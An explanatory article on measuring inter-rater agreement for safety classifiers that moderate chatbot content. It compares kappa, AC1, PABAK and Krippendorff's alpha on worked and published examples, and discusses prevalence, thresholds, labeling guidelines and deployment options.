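# When Low Inter-Rater Agreement Should Block Deployment of a Safety Classifier

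## Safety classifiers, their labels and the decision to deploy

A safety classifier is a model that labels content as harmful or not under a stated policy. Chatbot developers run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and social platforms run them on posts and images. The industry also calls them filters, guards or moderation models. Some are small networks built only for this task, and others are general-purpose language models following written instructions.

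Developers train and test safety classifiers on human judgments. People who read the same text often disagree about whether it is harmful, and inter-rater agreement is the extent to which they give the same label. Low agreement complicates the decision to release a classifier. The classifier's error rate measures how often it differs from the human labels, which is hard to interpret when the humans disagree with each other.

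### From score to action

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's free moderation model, shows the usual parts of a safety classifier. The model takes text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories. A higher score means greater confidence that the content belongs in the category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only violence is flagged.

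A classifier flags content as harmful when its score exceeds a threshold. Some products use grades instead of decimal scores. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes four severity levels (safe, low, medium, high) for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. The default setting blocks medium and above, and customers can change this threshold for each category.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that checks a chatbot's answer one sentence at a time and cuts it off once the probability of harm reaches a threshold. With the threshold at one half, the guard interrupted 95.0 percent of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5 percent of benign ones. The researchers chose that setting to catch harm early. A developer who wanted to interrupt fewer benign answers would have to let more harmful ones through.

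Products differ more in how they act on a flag than in their classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT automatically blocks responses that the company's classifiers identify as breaching the model's safety training. When Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier flags a conversation with its chatbot Claude, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a process with more steps for adults who opt in. An automated system flags a conversation, a small team of trained people reviews it, and if they see a serious safety concern, ChatGPT notifies a friend or relative whom the user has nominated. A product could also warn the user, log the flag without telling them, or suspend their account.

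Mistakenly messaging a user's parent is more serious than mistakenly showing the user a banner, which is only briefly irritating. This is presumably why OpenAI has people review a case before a message is sent. OpenAI likewise tells outside developers in its guide to treat scores as signals for their own policies, "not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model, so a threshold that worked at release can stop working well even if nobody changes it.

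### Errors, and how common harm is

A classifier can raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless, or it can miss something harmful. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gives an example of each. Two language models flagged a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Another model did not flag a statement, free of slurs, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

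Hu ran general-purpose models and dedicated guard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, and about half of the items were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the benign items and missed only 8 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent of the benign items but missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. A single accuracy figure would not show whether a model's errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

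Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Raising a threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a Polish-language filter already in public use. The first version flagged crime-related text too readily, so the team corrected only the threshold. In the smaller of their two models, precision on real user prompts rose from 67 to 78 percent, while recall on a benchmark consisting almost entirely of crime prompts fell from 70 to 56 percent.

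Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful, which can be tiny in live traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of such messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 450 of the 500 that contain these signs and wrongly flag 9,995 of the other 999,500. Its precision would be 450 out of 10,445, or about 4 percent. At a prevalence of 5 percent, the same classifier would have a precision of about 83 percent. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

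Because harmful content is rare, testers collect extra for their test sets. Unless they then reweight the results to match production traffic, the measured precision will usually be much higher than the precision users experience. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) sampled 200 suspected-harmful and 1,000 presumably clean conversations for each category, and then reweighted the results in this way.

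Nor is there a best classifier independent of all this. Hu scores expected cost as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is prevalence, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. Take a prevalence of 5 percent. With misses and false alarms equally costly, OLMo-2-7B comes out at about 0.12 and the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which has false-alarm and miss rates of 19 and 9 percent, at about 0.18. So the model that misses more than half of the harm is the cheaper one. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the figures become 0.36 and 0.22 and the order reverses. For self-harm advice most people would set λ well above one, but the number is a value judgment and no test result supplies it.

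### Where the labels come from

All of these rates depend on knowing which items are harmful. In practice, a developer writes a guideline, raters apply it, and a rule such as a vote turns their answers into a reference label, which the test treats as correct.

Labeling guidelines vary enormously in detail. OpenAI's moderation guide defines its category for self-harm instructions in one sentence, as content that encourages acts of self-harm or gives instructions or advice on how to commit them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses a full paragraph to define much the same category. Its definition includes methods and encouragement even when the user has mentioned no plan. It excludes metaphor, as well as harm-minimization advice that lowers risk without enabling self-harm. In one example of a message that does not count, a chatbot explains that the user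 is legally free to refuse medication unless there is a court order. The stated reason, which a psychiatrist might well dispute, is that stopping medication is not clearly harmful without further context.

Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, argue that deployed definitions of one or two sentences leave raters to fill the gaps with their own prior understanding. Their own document for harassment runs to more than 300 lines, which they concede is more than a human rater can keep in mind. Even with such documents, when three human raters judged whether the user intended harm, they were not unanimous in 301 of every 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime and 23 of every 1,000 for hate speech.

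The boundary between safe and unsafe content is partly a matter of choice. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two versions of a classifier called Aegis-Guard, whose training data has a middle category of content that "needs caution". The Defensive version treats that content as unsafe and the Permissive version treats it as safe, and neither is a mistake.

The raters may be volunteers, hired annotators or specialists. More than 1,500 volunteers labelled the Bielik Guard data, with seven or eight ratings per text. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a psychologist and two counselors or therapists each independently rated 90 simulated conversations. Voting rules also vary. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), three annotators judged each of 1,000 image-text pairs, and the majority set the final label. Yadav's *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) counts a comment as toxic if at least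 half of its raters said so, while Wróbel and colleagues require 60 percent. A text that 55 percent of raters find harmful would therefore be labelled harmful under Yadav's rule but safe under theirs.

Developers usually use the same labels for training and testing. Wróbel and colleagues train on the percentage of volunteers who chose each category but test against the 60 percent cut-off, which discards the disagreement those percentages record. The same pool of volunteers labelled the training texts and the held-out test texts. If those volunteers share a blind spot, the classifier will tend to learn it, and the test will count the resulting errors as correct. The team also declined to report conventional agreement statistics, arguing that these assume a single correct label. Their filter, which includes a self-harm category, is therefore in public use without a published agreement figure.

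Labels also cost money, so evaluators sometimes label only part of their test data. To test their filter on 3,000 real prompts, Wróbel and colleagues paid for human labels only on texts that at least one of the compared classifiers had flagged. The smaller model flagged about 85 prompts, of which 66 were harmful. The number of harmful prompts that none of the classifiers flagged is unknown.

### The options open to a developer

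In a full release, the classifier triggers its action on all the traffic and all the categories it covers. In a narrow deployment, the developer limits the release to certain harm categories, score ranges or mild actions. Meta moved toward narrow deployment in January 2025. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, announcing that its filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations and require much higher confidence before a takedown. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user report. Anthropic's banner is narrow in another sense, since the classifier detects a wide range of content, including fiction about suicide, but the consequence is slight.

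A third option is shadow mode, in which the classifier runs on live traffic and the developer records its decisions without acting on them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this "detect mode" and recommends it for finding false alarms and misses before deployment. Shadow mode still requires human labels. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020), a practitioner's account of launching text classifiers, describes staff checking a sample of the recorded decisions by hand, which let the team measure precision and recall within days. If two checkers would have disagreed about those decisions, low agreement is a problem for the new labels too.

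Finally, the developer can block the classifier, which means keeping it from making or triggering decisions about real users. Social Media Today reports that Meta does this to automated systems already in use, deactivating those that make too many mistakes while it works to improve them. The digital-rights group EFF says companies should automate removals and suspensions only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes", whether or not people review the results.

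Blocking a classifier can leave a worse safeguard in place, which is easy to overlook. The fallback may be an older filter. A Polish chatbot company that turned down Bielik Guard because 22 percent of its flags were wrong might fall back on Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger multilingual model from Meta. In the test by Wróbel and colleagues, 86 percent of that model's flags were wrong, judged by its own definition of harm. The fallback may also be human review, which is limited too. Meta sends unclear posts to reviewers and has to rank them by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. Or the only fallback may be the chatbot's own training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse self-harm instructions but acknowledges that this training can degrade over long conversations, which is where a second check would be useful.

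Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the AI industry, notes that millions of people rely on chatbots as their primary or only source of mental health support.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has built a filter to catch harmful advice about self-harm in its chatbot's answers. Before releasing the filter, the company collects 1,000 answers, and two raters independently label each one using the same guideline.

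| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: harmful** | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| **Rater A: safe** | 30 | 900 | 930 |
| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The two raters give the same label to 940 outputs, a raw agreement of 94 percent, but 900 of those are outputs that both found safe. Of the 100 outputs that at least one rater found harmful, they agree on only 40. Kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two people would reach by chance, is therefore lower than the raw agreement.

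The two raters are equally strict, since each calls 70 outputs harmful, but they disagree about which ones. With only two raters, no majority can settle a split, so the company needs another rule. Prevalence in the test set is 4 percent if an output counts as harmful only when both raters say so, and 10 percent if one vote is enough. A majority vote with a third rater would give a figure somewhere in between.

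Disagreement on this scale is not unusual for the subject. When psychiatrists and psychologists judged chatbot responses in serious mental health situations for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle adolescents' mental health, held two calibration sessions for its three clinicians. They still disagreed, and their agreement was 0.55 on alpha, a statistic similar to kappa on which 1 is perfect. The category is also hard for classifiers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the moderation model scores 0.673 for self-harm instructions, on a measure that summarizes precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. Of the 13 categories, only threatening harassment scores lower.

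The company has a filter, a test set, and 60 outputs that two people with the same instructions labelled differently. The disagreements might come from careless labelling, a gap in the guideline, or contested items, on which careful raters who follow the guideline still disagree. May the company release the filter?

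## How agreement is measured, and why the statistics conflict

The company's two raters disagreed on 60 of 1,000 outputs. Depending on the statistic, their agreement is 0.94, 0.54 or somewhere in between, so a developer who chooses the statistic after seeing the labels more or less chooses the verdict too. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a comparison of 43 measures for unordered categories alone. Knowing six of them is enough to follow most of the work on safety classifiers.

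### Six statistics on one table

Call a the number of outputs that both raters find harmful (40), b the number that only rater A finds harmful (30), c the number that only rater B does (30), d the number that both find safe (900), and n the total (1,000). Raw agreement is then

Pa = (a + d) / n = 940 / 1,000 = 0.94

Kappa and several related statistics start from an estimate of chance agreement, Pe, and measure how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

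(Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Cohen's kappa, AC1 and PABAK all have this form and differ only in Pe.

For Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, chance means that each rater keeps their own rate of flagging but hands out the flags blindly. If pA and pB are the shares of outputs that A and B call harmful, then

Pe = pA × pB + (1 − pA) × (1 − pB)

Both shares are 0.07 here, so Pe is 0.0049 + 0.8649, or about 0.87, and kappa is 0.0702 / 0.1302 = 0.54.

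The statistician Kilem Gwet introduced AC1 as a replacement for kappa on lopsided data. In Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, the chance term depends on p, the average of the two raters' shares:

Pe = 2p(1 − p)

This gives a Pe of 0.13 and an AC1 of 0.93. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets Pe at one half regardless of the ratings, so the formula simplifies to 2Pa − 1, which is 0.88.

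Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Its general form is 1 − Do / De, where Do is the disagreement observed and De the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters, two labels and no missing data, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, simplifies it to

α = 1 − (N − 1) × (b + c) / (N₁ × N₀)

where N is the number of labels (2,000), N₁ the number of "harmful" labels (140) and N₀ the number of "safe" ones (1,860). The result is 0.54. One way to picture it is to put all 2,000 labels in a bag and draw two at random. They will differ 13 percent of the time, while the two labels on a real output differ 6 percent of the time, and alpha is one minus the ratio. It can be brutal on small samples: in Krippendorff's worked example, two observers agree on six items out of ten and alpha is 0.095. The full version copes with any number of raters, with gaps in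 the data and with ordered scales, which makes it convenient for larger labelling projects.

Agreement on the harmful class alone leaves out the outputs that both raters found safe:

2a / (2a + b + c) = 80 / 140 = 0.57

In the example, when one rater calls an output harmful, the other does so 57 percent of the time.

| Statistic | Matches attributed to chance, per 1,000 outputs | Value |
|---|---|---|
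| Raw agreement | 0 | 0.94 |
| AC1 | 130 | 0.93 |
| PABAK | 500 | 0.88 |
| Harmful-class agreement | no chance term; omits the 900 joint-safe outputs | 0.57 |
| Cohen's kappa | 870 | 0.54 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 870 | 0.54 |

### What counts as chance

The gap between 0.93 and 0.54 comes almost entirely from how the two statistics treat the 900 outputs that both raters called safe. If two people each flagged 7 percent of the 1,000 outputs at random, they would both pass about 865 and both flag about 5, for about 870 matches. The real raters both passed 900 and both flagged 40, for 940 matches. Kappa divides the 70 matches they gained over chance by the 130 they could have gained, which gives 0.54.

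Gwet objects that nobody labels this way. Raters guess only when they are unsure, and most of the time they are sure. Someone who reads a soup recipe and labels it safe isn't guessing. Gwet therefore estimates how often at least one rater guessed, using the quantity 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when the two labels are equally common and shrinks toward 0 as one label takes over. In the example it is 0.26. A guess produces a match half the time, so about 130 of the 940 matches were due to chance. Excluding those leaves 810 matches out of a possible 870, or 0.93.

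This seems right as a description of how people read, but it can hide disagreement about the rare class. Gwet illustrates the "paradox" of kappa with two raters who classify 125 people as having or lacking some trait. They agree on 118 people, a raw agreement of 0.944, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet expects a high score here, and AC1 gives 0.94. But all 118 matches are positives, and the other seven people were each called negative by only one rater. If "negative" meant "harmful", the two raters would never have agreed on what to block. For a filter meant to find the rare class, −0.03 is therefore the more useful number. Krippendorff likewise interprets an alpha of zero as meaning that the observers cannot tell the items apart.

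PABAK's coin-toss baseline has a different weakness, which is that labels nobody uses inflate the score. Hayes and Krippendorff point this out in discussing this family of statistics, which they call S. The general version of PABAK sets Pe at one divided by the number of labels available. If the company had offered its raters five labels and they had given every output the same "harmful" or "safe" label as before, Pe would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 and the score would have risen from 0.88 to 0.925.

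Cohen's kappa has also been criticized for using each rater's own flagging rate to calculate chance agreement (Pe). For the same number of disagreements, two raters who differ in strictness get a lower Pe, and so a higher kappa, than two who flag equally often. The effect is small here. If rater A alone had flagged all 60 outputs on which the raters split, kappa would rise from 0.539 to 0.545 and alpha would stay at 0.539. With two raters and a large sample, it hardly matters which of the two statistics a developer computes. A more practical problem is that neither would show that A had flagged 100 outputs and B only 40, which the company would want to know before rewriting its guideline.

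### The prevalence effect

Suppose the same company had a different test set, on which the raters agreed that 470 outputs were harmful and 470 were safe, and disagreed on 60, with 30 in each direction. Raw agreement would still be 0.94. Kappa would be 0.88, because two raters who each flagged half the outputs at random would match on only 500, compared with 870 at the flagging rate in the first test set. AC1, alpha and PABAK would also be 0.88. The statistics conflict only when one label is much rarer than the other, which is nearly always the case for safety classifiers.

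Gwet works out how the effect arises. Assume that each rater is right with probability s, on harmful and safe items alike, and that their errors are independent. Raw agreement then does not depend on prevalence at all. Kappa does. With π for prevalence,

κ = (2s − 1)² π(1 − π) / [(2s − 1)² π(1 − π) + (1 − Pa) / 2]

For two raters who are each right 97 percent of the time, this gives:

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Harmful-class agreement |
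|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

PABAK is 0.88 in every row. Gwet takes results like these as evidence that kappa is unreliable when prevalence is extreme, since the raters are equally skilled throughout. The last column, however, suggests that the "harmful" labels become less trustworthy when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 1 percent, each rater correctly flags about 10 outputs in 1,000 and wrongly flags about 30, so three-quarters of the outputs they call harmful are safe. A classifier's precision falls for the same reason, and a kappa of 0.23 reasonably reflects this problem with the labels.

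The model probably overstates rater error, because most safe text is far from the boundary with harmful text and raters will not get 3 percent of it wrong. If we instead add 10,000 plainly harmless outputs to the original 1,000, and both raters label all of them safe, raw agreement rises to 0.995, AC1 to 0.994 and PABAK to 0.989. Kappa rises from 0.54 to 0.57, and harmful-class agreement stays at 0.57. Rarity alone therefore does not lower kappa, which falls when harmful outputs become rarer and raters keep disagreeing at the same rate.

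The same exercise shows that a developer could easily make a classifier's labels look more reliable by adding obviously harmless items, such as soup recipes, to the test set. Raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK would all rise, whether or not the raters can recognize harmful advice about self-harm.

It also means that a kappa applies only to the test set it was measured on. Kappa may be much higher on a set enriched with suspected harm than on live traffic.

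### How many items are enough

Kappa from a sample is an estimate, and a rough standard error for it is

SE ≈ √(Pa(1 − Pa) / n) / (1 − Pe)

For the company's 1,000 outputs, the standard error of kappa is 0.058, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.43 to 0.65. With 100 outputs in the same proportions, the interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.90, which rules out very little. Only ten of those 100 outputs show whether the raters agree on what to flag. Both raters flagged four of them and split on the other six. Changing one rater's label on one output could lower kappa to 0.42 or raise it to 0.64.

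Adding the 10,000 harmless outputs above would only reduce the standard error from 0.058 to 0.056. To narrow the interval much further, the company has to find more outputs that at least one rater considers harmful, which is the expensive part.

A bigger sample won't reconcile the statistics either, because AC1 and kappa estimate different quantities and would converge on different values. For the 1,000 outputs, AC1's interval is roughly 0.91 to 0.95, far from kappa's.

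Hayes and Krippendorff prefer to estimate the uncertainty in alpha by bootstrapping rather than with a formula. This means drawing repeated random samples from the existing labels and recomputing alpha each time to see how much it varies. It also gives the probability that the true alpha is below the user's chosen minimum. In their example, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, and alpha was 0.76. The probability that the true value was below 0.70 was about 1 percent, and the probability that it was below 0.80 was about 95 percent, so the data would very likely meet a minimum of 0.70 but not one of 0.80. They dismiss the more familiar significance test, which asks whether agreement is better than chance, because agreement can pass that test and still be far too poor to rely on.

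A normal approximation gives the same kind of estimate for the company. With 1,000 outputs, the probability that its true alpha is below 0.667, a common minimum, is about 99 percent. With 100 outputs, the probability is about 76 percent, and someone who wanted the filter released could reasonably say that alpha might still meet the minimum.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The best-known scale for kappa appears in Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

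| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch proposed their labels only to make descriptions of the strength of agreement consistent. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the one example in their paper, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same grade for 43 percent of the patients in Winnipeg and 48 percent of those in New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Both count as "fair" on the scale, a milder word than most people would use for two specialists who disagreed on more than half of their patients.

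ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual page for a program that helps researchers code texts, summarizes the advice in the 2019 edition of Krippendorff's textbook. Researchers should aim for an alpha of 1, can usually treat data as reliable from 0.800, and should not accept data below 0.667. Values in between support only tentative conclusions. The right cut-off depends on how the results will be used, and it should be stricter if they could endanger someone's life. Intended use is a better basis for a cut-off than a wish for consistent vocabulary, but 0.667 and 0.800 are still conventions because they don't follow from the formula for alpha. The psychiatrists who tested the fifth edition of their profession's diagnostic manual chose far more lenient cut-offs.

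The company's 0.54 is therefore "moderate" on one scale and unacceptable on the other. Its AC1 of 0.93, calculated from the same 1,000 pairs of labels, would be "almost perfect" on the Landis-Koch scale. Papers often quote the adjective without the number, or the number without the name of the statistic, and neither is much help to someone deciding on a release.

Krippendorff's rule also tells a researcher when to draw conclusions from coded data. A developer has to weigh the fallback safeguard as well.

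### Two sets of real harm labels

The statistics diverge in the same way on real labels. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people judge whether the chatbot's response went along with a malicious request in each of 1,050 prompt-response pairs. The raters agreed on 92.6 percent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.66 and a PABAK of 0.85. The researchers included PABAK because it is less sensitive to label imbalance.

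They also report that one rater flagged 161 pairs and the other 103, and the whole table can be worked out from those totals. Both raters flagged 93 pairs, the first alone flagged 68, and the second alone flagged 10. Harmful-class agreement is thus 0.70. Alpha is 0.662, just below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667, while the kappa of 0.664 counts as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The interval around that kappa, roughly 0.59 to 0.74, includes values on both sides of 0.667, so the outcome of a release rule based on that cut-off would depend on luck.

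Unlike the summary figures, the table also shows that the first rater flagged nine-tenths of what the second flagged, plus a good deal more. The two differ mostly in their threshold for calling a response harmful, which a clearer guideline might fix. The company's raters flag equally often but choose different outputs, which is harder to fix.

Mishra and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label all 41,944 pairs in their collection. On the audited sample, the model's kappa with the first rater was 0.83, compared with 0.66 between the two human raters. A team that replaced its second rater with the model without disclosing it would therefore have reported the higher figure. The model flagged 15.5 percent of the audited sample but only 3.7 percent of the full collection. Because harmful pairs were much more common in the audited sample, the human raters' kappa on the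 full collection could well be lower than 0.66.

Ratings on an ordered scale can produce a wider gap still. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings of how eight chatbots responded to 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Raters used five levels, from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". The researchers computed alpha and also AC2, the version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. Results for five of the chatbots show how little the two have in common:

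| Chatbot | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | AC2 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0.948 | 0.936 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 0.962 | 0.360 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 0.964 | 0.280 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 0.928 | 0.276 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 0.773 | 0.691 |

The raters' agreement was lowest for Mistral's Pixtral 12B when measured by AC2, but their alpha for Pixtral 12B was more than twice their alpha for GPT-5.

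Ford and colleagues attribute the combination of high AC2 and low alpha to the small size of the disagreements. For the Claude models and GPT-5, raters who differed were usually one level apart, and across all the chatbots the most common split was between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". This can explain only part of the gap, because alpha has an ordinal version that also makes allowance for near misses. On the newspaper articles that Hayes and Krippendorff used, the ordinal version gave an alpha of 0.76, compared with 0.48 when they ignored the order of the ratings. The rest of the gap presumably comes from skew. When nearly nine ratings in ten are at the bottom of the scale, alpha's expected disagreement is tiny, so a modest number of splits can match it and bring alpha down to about zero.

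GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same share of ratings at the bottom of the scale but very different alphas, so skew alone does not explain why the statistics conflict. Flat refusals, which give raters little to disagree about, account for 63 percent of GPT-4o's ratings but fewer than 2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers engaged with the prompt, so raters had to decide whether a partial or careful reply did any harm. Alpha reflected that difficulty, but AC2 did not.

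Whether a one-level disagreement matters depends on which levels the product acts on. If a filter blocks everything from "mildly harmful" upward, the most common disagreement in these data is about whether to block, and giving it partial credit makes no sense. If the filter acts only on "very harmful" answers, the same disagreement doesn't affect what gets blocked. A developer with graded labels should convert them to the filter's yes-or-no decision before measuring agreement.

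### What to report

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, reviewed 200 studies and found that researchers often failed to report agreement, and often relied on raw agreement when they did. Raw agreement by itself is nearly useless for a rare harm. It is still worth reporting alongside the other statistics, because a large gap between raw agreement and kappa shows that one label dominates.

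The most useful thing a developer can publish is the table of four counts: items flagged by both raters, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Readers can use it to compute every two-rater statistic in this section. With more than two raters, alpha and the distribution of votes per item serve the same purpose. If the developer wants headline figures, kappa or alpha together with harmful-class agreement would be a sensible pair, each with its interval. For the company, these are 0.54 (0.43 to 0.65) and 0.57 (about 0.47 to 0.66). Adding AC1 or PABAK does no harm as long as neither is reported alone.

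The report should give separate counts for each harm category. Berlin and Swanda's raters disagreed far more often over non-violent crime than over hate speech, so a pooled figure would describe neither category. Separate counts leave fewer harmful items in each category and widen the intervals, sometimes so much that the report should say nobody yet knows how well the raters agree. The report should also give the prevalence of harmful items in the test set and explain how the developer chose the items, since kappa depends on both.

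How the raters worked matters as much as how agreement is calculated. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, lists practices that raise agreement without making the labels more reproducible. They include recruiting raters who know each other well, training them thoroughly without documenting the training, and letting them discuss doubtful items until they agree. Agreement should therefore be measured on the labels raters assigned before any discussion. Calibration sessions are fine if the decisions made in them are added to the written guideline for later raters to read.

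A rater's consistency with their own earlier labels is inexpensive to measure but often left out. Krippendorff calls this stability and distinguishes it from replicability, which is agreement between different raters under the same instructions. Poor stability lowers replicability, so a low kappa between two raters may partly reflect each rater's inconsistency. The company can check by having rater A label the same 1,000 outputs again a month later, without seeing the first labels. If A reverses 50 labels, two people with identical views and A's level of care would also disagree on about 50 outputs, so inconsistency could explain most of A's 60 disagreements with B. If A reverses only five, the two raters have stable but different views of what counts as harmful advice, and asking them to concentrate harder will not make them agree.

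## Why raters disagree about harm

The company's raters split on 60 outputs, but kappa doesn't show why. Raters can disagree for four reasons, and a remedy for one does little for the others. They may make mistakes because they misread an item, get tired or click the wrong button. They may read a vague guideline differently, even when they are careful. They may lack context, such as the user's age or the rest of the conversation. Or they may understand everything and still disagree because their values or experience differ.

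Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, draw a similar distinction between operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. They object that majority voting, the usual way to resolve disagreements, treats all three alike. Their scheme has no separate category for missing context, but it should, because neither better raters nor a better rule can supply facts the raters weren't shown.

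| Cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | The same raters relabel the same items without seeing their first labels | Raters contradict themselves | Train or replace the raters |
| Vague guideline | Rewrite the rule and relabel | The split shrinks | Keep the new rule and relabel the other items it affects |
| Missing context | Supply the missing facts and relabel | The split shrinks | Give the same context to the raters and the classifier |
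| Differing values or experience | Ask a larger group after the other three tests | The split persists and people keep their positions | Choose a policy openly, or treat the item as contested |

### One split output, four tests

Suppose one of the 60 outputs is a chatbot's answer to someone who has been cutting themselves. It explains how to clean and dress the wounds and when to see a doctor. It adds that the user does not have to tell anyone until they feel ready. Rater A labels the answer harmful, and rater B labels it safe.

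The company first slips the answer into a later batch, and both raters repeat their original labels. One repeat is weak evidence, because two raters who chose labels by coin toss would both repeat them a quarter of the time. After three repeats, weeks apart, the chance of this falls to 1 in 64. Raters may remember a striking answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are, but carelessness is now an unlikely explanation for their disagreement.

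The guideline prohibits encouraging self-harm or giving instructions for it, but doesn't mention first aid. The company adds that advice which only limits an injury is safe, and that discouraging someone from seeking help is harmful. Both raters now accept the wound care advice, but they still disagree about the last sentence. A reads it as discouraging the user from seeking help, while B reads it as letting the user decide when to seek it.

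Raters A and B have so far seen only the chatbot's answer. The company now shows them the whole conversation, in which the user says they are 16, have told no adult and expect their parents to be furious. If the user had mentioned seeing a therapist every week, A might have been satisfied, which would have ended the dispute. But the raters still disagree, because A thinks a chatbot should always urge a 16-year-old to tell an adult, and B thinks that pressing the user to do so would drive them away.

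Finally, the company gives the conversation and the revised guideline to 20 more raters. Eleven call the answer harmful and nine call it safe. A month later, nearly all of them repeat their original label, so the answer is a contested item. Having 20 raters label each of the 60 split outputs once would take 1,200 labels, fewer than the 2,000 it took to find them.

The company could still end the disagreement by imposing a rule. If it required every answer to a minor to encourage telling a trusted adult, careful raters would all label this output harmful, including the nine who think the rule is wrong. Oesterling and colleagues concede that there is no sharp line between ambiguity and pluralism, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side. The company could also send the item to an adjudication panel, or ask raters for every label they consider reasonable.

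The third test has a problem if the classifier sees only the chatbot's answer when it runs, because labels that depend on the user's age will then test it on information it never receives.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Whether persistent disagreement is a fault in the labels depends on what the raters were supposed to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, in which raters give their own opinions, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, while a platform enforcing its own policy needs prescriptive ones.

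They tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and only their instructions differed. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
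| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters giving personal opinions, and the posts that divided the two groups did not differ systematically. People with a brief definition apparently fall back on their own views. This is a concern because the industry often defines a category of harm in one or two sentences.

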